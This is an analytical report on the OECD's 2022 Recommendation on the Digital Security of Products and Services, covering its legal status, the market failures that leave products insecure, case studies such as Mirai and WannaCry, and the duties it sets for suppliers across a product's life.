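# The OECD's 2022 Recommendation on the Digital Security of Products and Services

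## The Recommendation's origin, legal status and scope

The Recommendation of the Council on the Digital Security of Products and Services is a legally non-binding international instrument on the security of software, connected devices and related services. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of 38 mostly high-income countries, adopted it through its governing Council on 26 September 2022 and lists it as OECD/LEGAL/0481. The Council asks governments to make suppliers take responsibility for the security of their products throughout the products' life. A supplier is anyone who makes or provides such a product or part of one.

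*Understanding the Digital Security of Products* (de Salins, 2021) recounts that since the 1990s policy makers had concentrated on protecting organisations' information systems, such as the network a bank or ministry runs. They turned to the products that make up those networks only later, and then in narrow categories such as smartphones or the Internet of Things (everyday objects that contain code and connect to a network). The OECD instead addressed products as a whole, after concluding that market forces alone leave many of them too weakly protected.

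### What a Recommendation can and cannot do

The OECD Council can pass two kinds of act, Decisions and Recommendations. Decisions bind every member country except those that abstain at the time of adoption, according to the notes that accompany the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Digital Security Risk Management* (2015), the forerunner of the 2022 texts. Recommendations are not legally binding, but they "represent a political commitment to the principles they contain", in the words of the OECD's *Digital security* page, and the OECD expects Adherents to do their best to carry them out.

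The Recommendation's adherents are the OECD's member countries and any non-members that choose to adhere to it. The membership covers much of Europe, the United States, Canada, Japan, Korea, Australia, New Zealand, Israel, Türkiye and four Latin American countries. The European Union takes part in the OECD's work but is not a member. China and India are not members either, so manufacturers there will mostly encounter the Recommendation's ideas in the laws of the countries they export to.

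No court can enforce an OECD Recommendation, and a government that ignores one breaks no treaty. It places no direct obligation on manufacturers, so any pressure on them has to come from domestic government action, such as passing a law or changing what the government buys. A Recommendation offers broad agreement instead of legal force. Bernat and Crean, two officials in the OECD's science and technology directorate, describe its digital security Recommendations as a consensus among member countries and a commitment to build policy on it. Those countries regulate very differently. For operators of essential services such as energy and banking, the European Union has moved towards binding rules, while Japan and the United States have favoured voluntary guidance. Members would probably have had to settle that disagreement before adopting a binding text on products.

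The wording of a companion instrument adopted on the same day, the Recommendation on Digital Security Risk Management (OECD/LEGAL/0479), shows how gentle OECD Recommendations are. The OECD Council "recommends" actions to Adherents, "calls on" private organisations to follow the same principles and "invites" non-Adherents to take account of them. It "instructs" only its own committee, which must report on how far governments have implemented and publicised the text and whether it is still relevant. The first report is due within five years of adoption, and later ones at least every ten years. The 2015 version required a first report within three years and set no schedule after that. Ten years is a long interval given that the OECD itself says threats and technologies change constantly.

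### Digital security, risk and vulnerability

The companion Recommendation also supplies the basic vocabulary. Digital security risk is a category of risk, and risk is "the effect of uncertainty on objectives", a definition close to the one in international risk-management standards. The uncertainty here comes from using, developing or managing the digital environment in the course of any activity. It can arise when threats combine with vulnerabilities, and it does harm by disrupting one of three properties of data, systems and networks:

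- availability, when authorised users can no longer get at something they need;
- integrity, when somebody has altered it without authority;
- confidentiality, when it reaches people who should not have it.

Digital security is then the set of measures that people take to manage this risk.

Digital security risk is mainly about the consequences of an incident. Bernat and Crean give the example of ransomware, malicious software used for extortion, spreading through a hospital. The technical side of the incident is that some systems become unavailable and staff shut down others to contain the damage. The digital security risk is the effect on the hospital's work: danger to patients on the operating table, postponed surgery and perhaps a leak of personal data.

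In 2022 the Council added "physical safety" to the objectives at stake in the 2015 definition. The addition matters a good deal for products because a flaw in a connected car might injure someone, though a flaw in a spreadsheet program rarely would. De Salins points out that people tolerate far less risk once injury becomes possible.

The Council uses the word "vulnerability" in the companion text without defining it. De Salins defines it as a weakness in a product's code or design that a threat can exploit and that can lead to damage. This excludes ordinary bugs, which make a program misbehave but which an attacker cannot exploit, and misconfigurations, which are weaknesses in how someone has set up a product. An administrator can usually correct a misconfiguration by changing a setting, but a vulnerability is in every copy of the product that contains the faulty code and usually needs a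 patch, which in most cases only the party responsible for that code can write. Bernat and Crean use the term more widely, to include untrained staff and missing backups, but the narrower sense is more useful for a policy aimed at suppliers.

### Why prosperity, and why some risk remains

Bernat and Crean distinguish at least four sides of cybersecurity: technical operations, economic and social prosperity, criminal law enforcement, and national and international security. Different international bodies deal with each. Standards organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization write technical specifications, the Council of Europe and Interpol deal with cybercrime, and United Nations groups discuss conflict between states. The OECD has an economic and social mandate, so it keeps to the prosperity side and signals this by using the term "digital security" rather than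 "cybersecurity". Its work on products therefore does not cover questions such as who carried out an attack or how states should behave towards one another.

There is also a practical argument for the separation. Economic, defence and police ministries may share the same ultimate goal, but the OECD observes that their approaches and cultures differ, and it wants their policies to reinforce rather than undermine one another.

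Because the OECD treats security as a means to prosperity, it does not aim for as much security as possible. Protective measures cost money, delay products, make them harder to use and can restrict the openness that made the technology valuable. An organisation that faces a risk can reduce it, transfer it (to an insurer, for instance), avoid it or accept it. Avoiding all digital security risk would mean giving up digital technology. Some risk always remains because incidents can happen despite any safeguard, and the Council states in the companion text that "there is no absolute security".

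De Salins applies this reasoning to products. A common estimate is 20 to 100 vulnerabilities for every 2,000 lines of code, so it is unrealistic to demand a flawless product. The right degree of security depends on use. The same processor may be secure enough for a games console but not for an industrial control system. De Salins defines the optimum as the point beyond which more security would raise the price, or reduce usability or other qualities, by more than users would accept.

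The idea fits an organisation managing its own network better than it fits a product on sale. The people who decide how much risk to accept on their own network also bear a large part of that risk, whereas a product's supplier settles many of the trade-offs before the sale and the buyer has to trust that they are reasonable.

### From the 2018 Forum to the 2022 launch

The OECD published guidelines on the security of information systems in 1992 and replaced them in 2002 and again in 2015. The 2015 Recommendation consisted of risk-management principles and a guide to writing national strategies. It encouraged the responsible reporting and correction of vulnerabilities, but it had no provision specifically on the security of products.

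Work on that gap grew out of the first OECD Global Forum on Digital Security for Prosperity, held in Paris on 13 and 14 December 2018. The forum brought together 240 experts and 50 speakers from 40 countries, according to the OECD's summary of the event, *Roles and responsibilities of actors for digital security*. They discussed how to encourage security by design (building security in from the start of development), what certification can contribute, how researchers should disclose flaws, and whether a victim may "hack back" at an attacker.

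The OECD's Working Party on Security in the Digital Economy then prepared an analysis of the subject, which de Salins drafted. An informal group of 94 experts from government, business, the technical community and civil society sent comments and met in February and July 2020. The working party's parent body, the Committee on Digital Economy Policy, approved the analysis on 30 November 2020, and the OECD published it in February 2021. A second report, *Enhancing the digital security of products*, discussed what governments could do, including through transparency and a duty of care for suppliers. The OECD also produced two reports on the treatment of vulnerabilities in parallel. It intended the work on both topics to inform its review of the 2015 Recommendation.

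After the review, the Council abrogated the 2015 text on 26 September 2022 and adopted four Recommendations proposed by the committee. One carried over the principles and another the national strategies, and the other two cover products and vulnerabilities respectively.

Ministers launched the set on 14 December 2022 at the committee's ministerial meeting in Gran Canaria, Spain. The OECD's *High-level Panel* (2022), which announced the launch session, criticises governments for often viewing cybersecurity only as a technical, national security or criminal matter. The OECD's *Chair's summary* (2022) describes the products and vulnerabilities texts as responses to "urgent needs". It also reports that members of a separate panel on the security of products and services called for swift implementation of the vulnerabilities Recommendation, but it mentions no such call from them for the products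 Recommendation.

The two bodies are now called the Digital Policy Committee and the Working Party on Digital Security, which reports to it. The working party's remit expressly includes better security in digital products and services. Its delegates discussed a 2026 report by Schmitt, Bernat and Kim, which drew on a roundtable about the fragmentation of cybersecurity rules.

### Seven Recommendations in four layers

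Three older Recommendations remain in force alongside the four from 2022. The *OECD Policy Framework on Digital Security* (OECD, 2022), a 38-page guide, arranges all seven in four layers to show how they fit together.

| Layer | Recommendation | Adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational | Digital Security Risk Management | 2022 |
| Strategic | National Digital Security Strategies | 2022 |
| Market | Digital Security of Critical Activities | 2019 |
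| Market | Digital Security of Products and Services | 2022 |
| Technical | Treatment of Digital Security Vulnerabilities | 2022 |
| Technical | Guidelines for Cryptography Policy | 1997 |
| Technical | Electronic Authentication | 2007 |

The foundational layer contains the principles that underlie everything else, and the strategic layer covers how a government turns them into a national plan. The market layer covers areas where the OECD judges that firms left to themselves will not provide enough security. It has two Recommendations. The one on critical activities concerns operators, such as hospitals, banks and power companies, whose failure would seriously harm society. The one on products and services concerns the suppliers that provide technology to those operators and everyone else.

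The products Recommendation is less clearly separated from the technical layer. In it, the OECD calls on suppliers to deal with vulnerabilities, which are also the subject of a separate Recommendation. That second text goes into more detail on the position of people outside the supplier, especially the researchers who find flaws and sometimes receive legal threats for reporting them.

### Which products and services it covers

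Bernat and Crean describe the Recommendation as covering products that contain computer code, such as software and Internet of Things devices, and associated services such as cloud computing. This very broad scope goes back to the 2021 analysis, in which de Salins included operating systems, applications, websites, connected cars and cameras, computers, phones, routers and cloud services, whether proprietary or open source, sold or given away.

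For De Salins, what the 2021 reports call "smart products" had to contain code and be able to connect to other things. The second condition was there because a connection makes a flaw likely to be exploitable. Bernat and Crean mention only the code. Few products with code now lack any connection, so the difference is probably small in practice.

The handling of services changed more visibly. De Salins followed economists in treating goods and services as two kinds of product, so a cloud service counted as a product. The final title names services separately, although in the preamble to the companion Recommendation the Council still refers to the text as one on "Digital Security of Products". The phrase "associated services" could cover only services that a product depends on, such as a home camera's remote server, or it could also cover cloud computing bought on its own. The broader reading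 seems more likely to be the intended one, since the 2021 analysis includes a case study on cloud services.

By November 2026 the OECD was applying the same principles to AI models and the products built on them. It reasons that AI systems run on the same software, cloud and networks as other digital systems, and that many AI-related incidents still have familiar causes. The principles fit AI imperfectly because, as the OECD acknowledges, reviewing the code cannot fully verify how an AI system will behave, and conventional patches cannot always fix its weaknesses. The extension appears in the OECD's general policy messages, which have less standing than an act of the Council.

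### The current review

In the same November 2026 material, the OECD stated that all seven Recommendations are under review "to ensure they remain fit for purpose", but gave no timetable or findings. The five-year deadline in the companion Recommendation falls on 26 September 2027. If the Council gave the products text the same clause, a first report on it would be due the same day. The OECD's other messages appear to focus on the growing divergence between national cybersecurity rules, which it regards as a burden on firms and cross-border co-operation, and on AI, for which it would rather have governments adapt existing frameworks than build parallel ones.

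## Why markets leave products insecure

The Recommendation rests on the economic claim that suppliers often know how to make a product more secure but have too little market incentive to do it. De Salins develops this claim by looking for gaps where a product's actual security falls short of the optimal level. The analysis covers each stage from the product's design until its owner stops using it, and at each stage it considers the whole value chain, meaning everyone who designs, supplies, sells, maintains or uses the product. For each gap, De Salins asks when it opens, who could close it and what keeps them from doing so.

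### From design to end of use

Some security gaps arise before a product goes on sale. Developers who build in security from the start can reduce flaws to about one in every 2,000 lines of code. Even at that rate, Android, with around 12 million lines, would contain about 6,000 flaws, and Windows 10, with more than 50 million, about 25,000. Attackers can exploit only some of these flaws, but nobody knows in advance which ones.

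Products therefore need updates during their commercial life, the period in which the supplier sells and supports them. Most attacks use vulnerabilities that have already been reported, and often a patch exists that users have not installed. Users can have good reasons to wait, since installing a patch may mean stopping a production line, and the patch itself can do harm. In 2012 an update to OpenSSL, a free encryption library, introduced the Heartbleed vulnerability, which affected about 17% of the web servers using this kind of encryption when it came to light in 2014. In 2017 attackers spread the NotPetya malware through the update mechanism of MeDoc, an accounting program that most Ukrainian companies used.

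Suppliers eventually stop issuing updates for a product, but users decide separately when to stop using it. The time between the two dates is the end-of-support gap. Suppliers usually count support from the day a product first goes on the market, so people who buy it later get updates for less time. Windows 7 came out in October 2009 and its extended support ended in January 2020, but PC makers could sell machines with it installed until October 2016. Someone who bought one that month got little more than three years of updates. Some attackers are also thought to keep a vulnerability secret until support ends, because the supplier will no longer patch it.

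### Why "code owner" rather than "vendor"

A customer with a faulty product normally turns to the vendor, the firm that sold it. This works badly for code. In 2017, for example, researchers found the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown, which affected almost all recent computers and smartphones and let attackers bypass system protections and read sensitive information such as login details. A phone company that had bought its processors from another firm could not repair the flaws.

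De Salins therefore uses the term "code owner" for whoever is best placed to fix a particular layer of code. In a smartphone, the chip manufacturer owns the code deep in the hardware, the operating-system designer owns the next layer, an open-source organisation may own a shared library, and each application's developer owns that application. Code owners in this sense are responsible for the code, whether or not they hold the intellectual property rights to it. The term does not change the vendor's legal duties to the customer.

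An EU expert group on liability had used the word "operator" for whoever benefits from a technology and controls its risk. De Salins considered the word but rejected it because readers might think of network operators. The term "code owner" came from a 2018 US Federal Trade Commission report on mobile security updates.

Naming an owner for each layer only helps if other suppliers know which layers their products contain. In June 2020 researchers disclosed Ripple20, a set of vulnerabilities in a small library from the 1990s that is probably in hundreds of millions of products. Many suppliers had trouble finding out whether their products were affected, and no law required vendors to list the components of their software. Even a known owner may lack the money for a repair, as with a library that volunteers maintain, or may write a patch that nobody further down the chain passes on. De Salins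 wants a coordinator for such cases and gives the example of Deutsche Telekom, which worked with router manufacturers in 2016 to speed up fixes during an attack.

### What buyers cannot see and what others pay

The gaps exist partly because security competes with other things suppliers want. In a new market, the first firm to attract customers may keep most of them, so a firm that spends months on testing can lose the market to a faster competitor. In a mature market, a supplier's main competitor may be its own older product, and ending updates is one way to get customers to replace it. Two market failures make these incentives worse.

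Information asymmetry exists when the seller knows much more than the buyer. The economist George Akerlof described the problem in 1970 using the example of used cars. Buyers cannot tell a good car from a bad one, so they offer an average price, the owners of good cars withdraw, and mostly bad cars remain. Software buyers can likewise compare prices and features but not the quality of code, so a supplier that spends more on security has trouble charging for it. Many consumers also assume that the law guarantees a minimum level of security. When organisations rushed to buy video-conferencing tools in 2020, few could compare their security, and many chose based on functions and ease of use.

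An externality is a cost that someone's choice imposes on other people. De Salins distinguishes this from moral hazard, in which one party to a chain of transactions takes a risk and another bears the loss. The owner of a camera with badly written firmware is a victim of moral hazard. If an attacker uses the camera to bring down a stranger's website, the stranger suffers an externality. The distinction matters in practice because better information might protect the owner but will do little for the stranger.

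De Salins illustrates the buyer's choice with a model that charts products by price and level of security. Customers choose among them according to how much risk they will accept. Innovation can add a product with much better security, and regulation can exclude products below a minimum. The model assumes that customers know each product's price and level of security, but De Salins concedes that real purchases involve many more variables and that most of them, apart from price, are difficult or impossible to measure.

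The following figures are invented for illustration. Two cameras do the same job, and each sells for what it costs to make. The losses are averages over the camera's life.

| | Basic camera | Secure camera |
|---|---|---|
| Price | €40 | €50 |
| Expected loss to the owner | €6 | €1 |
| Expected loss to other people | €14 | €2 |
| Total cost to society | €60 | €53 |

A buyer who cannot see security saves €10 by choosing the basic camera, and society is €7 worse off. A buyer who knows the true risks would still choose the basic camera, because it costs them €46 including expected losses, compared with €51 for the secure one. Information would be enough if €12 of the basic camera's €20 of harm fell on the owner, because the basic camera would then cost an informed buyer €52, €1 more than the secure one. A label that describes security can therefore correct the first market failure and leave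 much of the second in place.

### Mirai and the cost to strangers

Mirai, malware that began to spread in August 2016, is de Salins's main example of an externality. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reconstructs how it worked. An infected device scanned the internet for others that accepted remote logins and tried ten username and password pairs, chosen at random from a list of 62, many of them factory defaults. When a pair worked, the device reported it to a server, and a separate program logged in and installed the malware. The newly infected device then scanned for more devices while it waited for commands. The infected devices formed a botnet, a network under an attacker's control that could flood a target with traffic until the target stopped working.

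The targets included the journalist Brian Krebs, the French hosting company OVH and Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites. The attack on Dyn in October 2016 made Netflix, Spotify, Amazon and Twitter unavailable. De Salins reports that it cost Dyn and its clients an estimated USD 110 million or more. Dyn gave Antonakakis and colleagues about 107,500 internet addresses associated with the attack, so the cost was roughly USD 1,000 per address. Both the total cost and the address count are rough, but USD 1,000 is far more than the price of a cheap camera. The owners of the infected devices paid almost none of the cost and usually noticed nothing.

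The supplier chose the password and shipped the device with it, so the failure was partly one of security by default, although an owner who leaves the password unchanged has arguably misconfigured the device. Infections depended heavily on the market shares and design decisions of a handful of manufacturers, which strengthens the case for a policy aimed at suppliers. But national policy has limits, because Brazil, Colombia and Vietnam accounted for 41.5% of infections, while most of the targets were in the United States.

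The OECD's *Smart policies for smart products* (2021), a brief summarising that year's two reports, puts the number of devices in the Mirai botnet at "millions", which is too high. Antonakakis and colleagues counted the devices that were actively scanning at the start of each hour and found 200,000 to 300,000 for much of the period, with a brief peak of 600,000 in late November 2016. De Salins gives the 600,000 figure in the main account of Mirai but "millions" in the executive summary. The larger figure may come from a count of internet addresses. Antonakakis and colleagues saw 55.4 million addresses with Mirai's distinctive scanning pattern, but they warn against using such totals because a single device can appear under many addresses. The lower figure barely weakens the economic argument, since a few hundred thousand weak devices were evidently enough.

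### Three case studies

De Salins applied the method to three groups of products. The gaps differed a good deal.

| | Computers and smartphones | Consumer connected devices | Cloud services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Limited | Significant | Some, from storing many customers' data together |
| Commercial life | Medium; updates arrive or get installed late | Significant; often no way to update | The main gap; wrong settings and unclear duties |
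| End of support | Significant | Significant | Small; the provider can end access |
| Who could close the gaps | Operating-system designers, device makers, users | Component suppliers, device makers | Providers, customers |

The designers of the main operating systems do fairly well on security compared with others in the supply chain. Apple, Google and Microsoft have reputations to protect and corporate customers who demand security, so they have market incentives to invest in it. Security is weaker further along the chain, especially with Android. Phone makers and network operators each customise it, so one update can turn into dozens or hundreds of versions that each need testing. In 2015, University of Cambridge researchers looked for 11 known critical vulnerabilities and found that almost 88% of Android devices had at least one.

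Connected household devices did worst at every stage. Many came from manufacturers that had little experience with software and bought code from others. In 2017 researchers found that they could switch Aga's connected ovens on or off by text message. The company had no security team and issued no fix. The same year Germany banned Cayla, a talking doll that any nearby Bluetooth device could connect to. No rule on product security applied, so the regulator had to use an old law against spying equipment. A 2018 study of 331 consumer devices in the United Kingdom found that 90% of manufacturers had no policy for receiving vulnerability reports.

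A cloud provider can update its own software for every customer at once, but problems arise when customers do not know which security tasks are theirs. In 2019 an attacker gained access to the accounts and card applications of more than 100 million people through a badly configured firewall on a server managed by the bank Capital One and hosted by Amazon.

The ratings in the table are de Salins's judgements, based on published studies, known incidents and comments from experts, with no numerical threshold for a "medium" or "significant" gap. The conclusions do not fit the ratings well. De Salins calls the gaps during commercial life the most significant in all three cases, but rates them only medium for computers and smartphones. The OECD's brief does not repeat the claim that these gaps are the most significant.

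A more serious limitation is that none of this measures how much harm market failure causes. That would require a comparison with similar markets in which buyers had better information or suppliers paid for the damage. The brief cites estimates of the global cost of attacks that range from USD 100 billion to USD 6 trillion a year, but some of that harm would occur even in a well-functioning market. The case studies give good reason to think that incentives matter and differ between markets, but governments cannot use them to estimate how much a given rule would save.

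### WannaCry and the end-of-support gap

De Salins calls the end-of-support gap "a looming policy challenge" and reports that in January 2020 about 30% of desktop computers running Windows had a version past the end of support. The share that had gone without patches for long was probably much smaller. Windows 7 accounted for 25 percentage points, and its extended support had ended only that month. Windows 8.1 accounted for the other five, but de Salins's table shows that its extended support ran until January 2023. De Salins found no international statistics for connected household devices, but expected a worse problem because suppliers often support them for only one to three years and people may keep an oven for far longer.

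A small firm has little reason to replace software that still works, and a supplier cannot maintain every old version for free. In 2018 a Dutch court declined to make Samsung provide patches beyond the two years it had guaranteed. The consumer group that sued wanted at least four years from a phone's release.

The OECD's chief example of the danger is WannaCry, which struck on 12 May 2017. This ransomware encrypted the data on Windows computers, demanded payment in Bitcoin and spread without anyone having to click on anything. It used two attack tools, EternalBlue and DoublePulsar, which the US National Security Agency had presumably developed and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked in April. According to de Salins, it infected about 200,000 computers in more than 150 countries within days. Renault, Honda, Boeing and Britain's National Health Service (NHS) were among the victims,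 and estimates of the damage range from hundreds of millions to several billion euros. On the evening of 12 May, a security researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped WannaCry from locking more devices.

Microsoft's *MS17-010* (2017), the support page for its patch, dates the release to 14 March 2017, whereas De Salins and the OECD's brief both give April. The patch was therefore available before the tools leaked, and users of supported versions of Windows had 59 days to install it before the attack. Windows XP users did not have that chance because Microsoft had ended support for XP in April 2014, though around 10% of desktop computers still ran it in 2017. On 13 May, the day after the attack began, Microsoft released an emergency patch for XP and other unsupported versions. The speed of that release suggests that those users had lacked a patch more because of commercial policy than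 technical difficulty.

However, the *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, reports that most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7 rather than XP. Microsoft still supported Windows 7, but the devices' operators had not installed the patch. In an annex, De Salins acknowledges the same pattern worldwide, citing an article whose headline gives Windows 7's share of victims as 98%. WannaCry is therefore a better example of slow patching during a product's commercial life than of the end-of-support gap.

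The NHS case also complicates the focus on suppliers, because although Microsoft had written the faulty code, by May protection depended largely on its customers. NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, had sent out critical alerts about the patch in March and April, but it could not force local hospital trusts to act. It had inspected 88 of England's 236 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. The attack disrupted at least 80 trusts, and NHS England estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were lost. According to the National Audit Office, properly managed firewalls would have protected even the unpatched organisations.

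### The industry's objections

The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of technology companies, commented on a draft of the analysis. It broadly supported the conclusions but objected to the length, the choice of case studies and several core positions. The final text meets some of these objections but does not identify which passages the comments prompted.

The final version clearly answers two of the coalition's objections. The coalition argued that information asymmetry goes both ways, because a seller may not know where and how a customer will use a product. De Salins includes this point and suggests that suppliers study likely uses during design. The coalition also complained that the draft compared digital security with traditional product safety without allowing for deliberate attack. The published analysis lists intention as the first difference between the two fields.

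The coalition got less on other points. It wanted computers separated from smartphones, since desktop users can usually get patches directly and phone users often cannot. De Salins kept them together and added a note that the architectures differ but the challenges are "quite similar". That seems a weak reply, given how much of the evidence on late updates concerns Android alone. The coalition thought open-source software deserved a case study, but it appears in an annex on future research. The coalition also said that most attackers get in through techniques that rely on users, such as phishing. De Salins discusses stolen passwords in the cloud study but does not discuss phishing at length. The recommendations for cloud services still include data portability, which the coalition considered irrelevant.

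The sharpest disagreement was over what happens to code after support ends. De Salins suggests that suppliers could let others maintain abandoned products, for instance by depositing the source code with a trusted third party, and raises the possibility of requiring this when a supplier goes bankrupt. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord called such ideas impractical because companies reuse old code in new products and would not give up their intellectual property. De Salins accepts that the code is often similar but argues that if a supplier is already patching it in newer products, keeping the old one secure should not cost much. This argument is persuasive about writing a patch but less so about testing it, which the supplier would still have to do on every old device.

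## What suppliers are asked to do over a product's life

Suppliers' duties under the Recommendation are indirect, since they depend on what governments do. According to Bernat and Crean, suppliers should practise security by design and by default, treat vulnerabilities and co-ordinate with others about them, adopt responsible end-of-support policies, and co-operate with the other code owners in the supply chain. Governments can also act to get buyers more information. The list contains no figures, such as a minimum number of years of updates or a deadline for a patch.

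A hypothetical home router shows what this would involve. A small firm designs the router and writes its settings page. It buys the Wi-Fi chip and the chip's built-in software from a much larger company, and takes the operating system and several libraries from open-source projects. The router is on sale from January 2027 to December 2029. Half the buyers get it from an internet provider, which puts its own branding on the software.

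### Design and default settings

To practise security by design, the router firm would first ask what an attacker might want, such as the household's traffic or control of the router. It would limit what each part of the software can do and test the settings page with hostile input. It would also need to include a way to install updates and enough memory for updates to grow, since it can add neither after the sale. The duty is a response to the habit of "build first, patch later", which the OECD considered common in 2021 because suppliers rush to reach the market.

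Outsiders have trouble checking whether a firm has done any of this, because security by design is a way of working and little of it is visible in a finished product such as a router. The OECD found that guidelines and technical standards for connected devices were widely available but not widely used, so another request to follow them will probably achieve little unless something else changes the firm's incentives.

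Security by default is much easier to check. A tester can check whether a new router has a unique password, whether anyone can reach its settings page from the internet, and whether it installs updates automatically. The Mirai malware spread through devices that would have failed the password test.

Some default settings inconvenience users. An automatic update restarts the router, and a household with a medical alarm may want to choose when that happens. If the most secure Wi-Fi setting shuts out an old printer, some owners will turn the setting off and may end up with less protection than a milder default would have given them. The OECD aims for enough security for the intended use, which suggests that the firm should consider such reactions, but it leaves the firm to decide how much inconvenience is too much.

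### Flaws found after the sale

Developers' duty to treat vulnerabilities includes looking for flaws in their own code, writing fixes and distributing them through the supply chain towards users. They also accept reports of flaws from outsiders. Co-ordinated vulnerability disclosure is the practice of reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before anyone makes it public.

Suppose that in 2028 a researcher finds that a specially written web request lets a stranger control the router's settings. The firm needs a public address for such reports and somebody who can reproduce the problem. It then has to write a patch, test it on every hardware version and agree with the researcher on a date for publishing the details. A firm that ignores or threatens the researcher puts its customers' security at risk because, as Bernat and Crean point out, the researcher may be tempted to publish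 without waiting for a patch.

A finished patch still has to reach the products that need it. The OECD's *Good practice guidance on the co-ordination of digital security vulnerabilities* distinguishes between code owners, who "handle" vulnerabilities, and system owners, who run the product and "manage" them. This division suits a bank with an IT department better than a family, which is the system owner of its router but may not know that the router contains software. Automatic updates, which the OECD recommended in 2021 along with disclosure policies, solve much of this problem by shifting most of the system owner's work to the supplier.

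It is unclear how quickly the firm should act. In the companion Recommendation on risk management, the OECD Council tells organisations to "seek out and appropriately address vulnerabilities as soon as possible". This flexibility makes sense because a firm with two engineers can do less in a week than Microsoft can, and some flaws are too minor to justify the risk of a hurried patch. But it also makes it hard to tell a careful supplier from a negligent one, so a regulator who wanted to act against a slow firm would need a more exact standard from elsewhere.

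### Responsible end of support

The router firm promises five years of updates from launch, so support ends in December 2031. A customer who buys one of the last routers in December 2029 gets two years of updates. If that customer keeps it for eight years, the end-of-support gap lasts six years. If the firm had counted the five years from the last sale, the gap would be three years, but the firm would have to keep testing patches for a product that no longer brought in revenue.

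The firm's policy is "responsible" if the word means announcing the date in advance and keeping to it, but falls well short if it means supporting the router for as long as people can reasonably be expected to use it. In 2021 the OECD said that such policies could cover the length of support and how easily people can repair a product, but it set no minimum for either. This is probably the vaguest of the duties, and the OECD expected the problem it addresses to grow, with billions of connected devices losing support over the following decade.

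When support ends, the firm can warn owners through the router's app and use its last update to switch off remote access and other features that attackers often use. These steps reduce the danger from undiscovered flaws but cannot remove it. The firm can also encourage owners to replace the router, and the new model may well be more secure. But the firm profits from each replacement, so its advice on when to buy is not impartial.

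### Co-operation among code owners

The hardest case for the router firm is a flaw in software that it did not write. If the flaw is in the Wi-Fi chip's software, only the chip company can repair it, and that company may send the patch to its biggest customers first. The router firm then tests the patch and passes it to the internet provider, which adds its branding and tests it again. Households that bought their router from the provider are the last to be protected, and while they wait, attackers can work out the flaw by studying the updates that the bigger customers have already published.

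The duty to co-operate is meant to shorten these delays, but the router firm has little power over a much larger supplier. If it asked for a contract guaranteeing patches for five years, the chip company could refuse. The companion Recommendation assigns responsibility according to people's roles, the context and "their ability to act", so most of the responsibility here would fall on the chip company. A government that wanted this result would have to deal with the chip company directly, and the company may well be in another country.

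### What buyers should know

In 2021, the OECD identified six areas where customers needed more information. They include a product's technical features (such as whether it can receive updates), the supplier's policies (such as when support ends), the origin of the components, and the results of third-party evaluations.

A household can use the date on which updates end to compare a router supported until 2031 with one supported until 2034. A list of software components is no use to a household, but when somebody announces a flaw in a library, an internet provider can search the list and see at once whether its routers are affected. After Ripple20, suppliers without such lists struggled to tell whether their products were affected. The firm should therefore put the date on the box and make the component list available to professional buyers.

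Buyers also need a reason to believe a supplier's claims, since even a careless supplier can advertise "strong security". Bernat and Crean mention audits, inspection tests and certification as forms of third-party evaluation. An audit can examine how the supplier works, such as whether anyone reads the reports that researchers send. A test examines the router itself. In certification, an independent body confirms that the product or the supplier meets a published standard.

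All three cost money, which burdens small firms more than large ones. Tests also go out of date quickly, because the first update changes the software that was tested. If each new version needed a new certificate, firms would have a reason to delay patches. An audit of a firm's procedures should stay valid longer, though it gives less direct evidence about any one router.

### From the 2021 principles to the 2022 duties

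The OECD's 2021 policy discussion, *Enhancing the digital security of products*, had already set out much of this. It proposed six principles, including a five-part "duty of care" for suppliers. The table compares these five parts with the 2022 duties, using Bernat and Crean's description and, for proportionality, a summary by the ITU (2023), the United Nations agency for telecommunications.

| 2021 policy discussion | 2022 Recommendation |
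|---|---|
| Transparency and information sharing | Kept |
| Awareness and empowerment of users and researchers | No separate counterpart |
| Responsibility and duty of care | Kept as "responsibility" |
| – security by design | Kept |
| – security by default | Kept |
| – dynamic management of digital security | Now the treatment and co-ordination of vulnerabilities |
| – digital security of the organisation | No separate counterpart |
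| – responsible end-of-life policies | Kept, as "end of support" |
| Co-operation among all parties and countries | For suppliers, co-operation among code owners |
| Innovation and competition | No separate counterpart |
| Proportionality | Kept |

Some of the missing items appear elsewhere in the OECD's framework. For instance, the OECD wants national strategies to cover awareness and research.

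A more serious omission from the list is the supplier's own security. An attacker who broke into the router firm could send malware to every customer as an official update, much as the NotPetya attackers did through MeDoc. The companion Recommendation on risk management does cover organisations' security, and its preamble mentions supply-chain attacks. But it is written for organisations in general, which suffer much of the damage when their own defences fail. Most of the damage from a breach at the router firm would fall on its customers, which is a good reason to treat the firm's own security as a duty to them.

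Bernat and Crean's account also replaces the phrase "duty of care" with "responsibility." In many countries, courts use "duty of care" when they decide whether someone must pay for harm caused by negligence, whereas "responsibility" has no such settled meaning. The new wording looks softer but has little practical effect, since a Recommendation could not have created legal liability with either term.

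### Proportionality and firm minimums

According to the ITU's summary, the Council recommends policies that are proportionate to the risk and that start with a "light-touch approach" based on voluntary measures, before governments explore whether they need mandatory ones. This addresses both how much security a product should have and, separately, how much compulsion a government should use.

The OECD argued in 2021 that requirements which suit one market may be wrong for another, and few people would want a toy to meet the same standard as a pacemaker. It is harder to decide whose risk counts. Bernat and Crean describe an ideal market in which security measures are proportionate to the risk that a product's users face. By that test, a home router needs only modest protection, because most households would lose little if someone took it over. The risk to strangers is much greater, since an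 attacker who controls 200,000 routers can bring down other people's websites. A proportionate rule for routers has to account for that risk too, and so call for more security than their owners would choose to pay for.

Some firm minimum requirements fit this approach, and others conflict with it. Giving each device its own password is cheap and makes sense for almost anything that accepts a login, so proportionality offers hardly any grounds for exceptions. Ten years of updates might be right for a router or an oven but wasteful for a novelty lamp. Bernat and Crean discuss a related problem in rules for operators of critical activities, where very detailed rules soon go out of date and very general ones leave firms unsure how to comply. The same is true of product rules. A short list of cheap, checkable minimums, with everything else depending on risk, would limit both problems.

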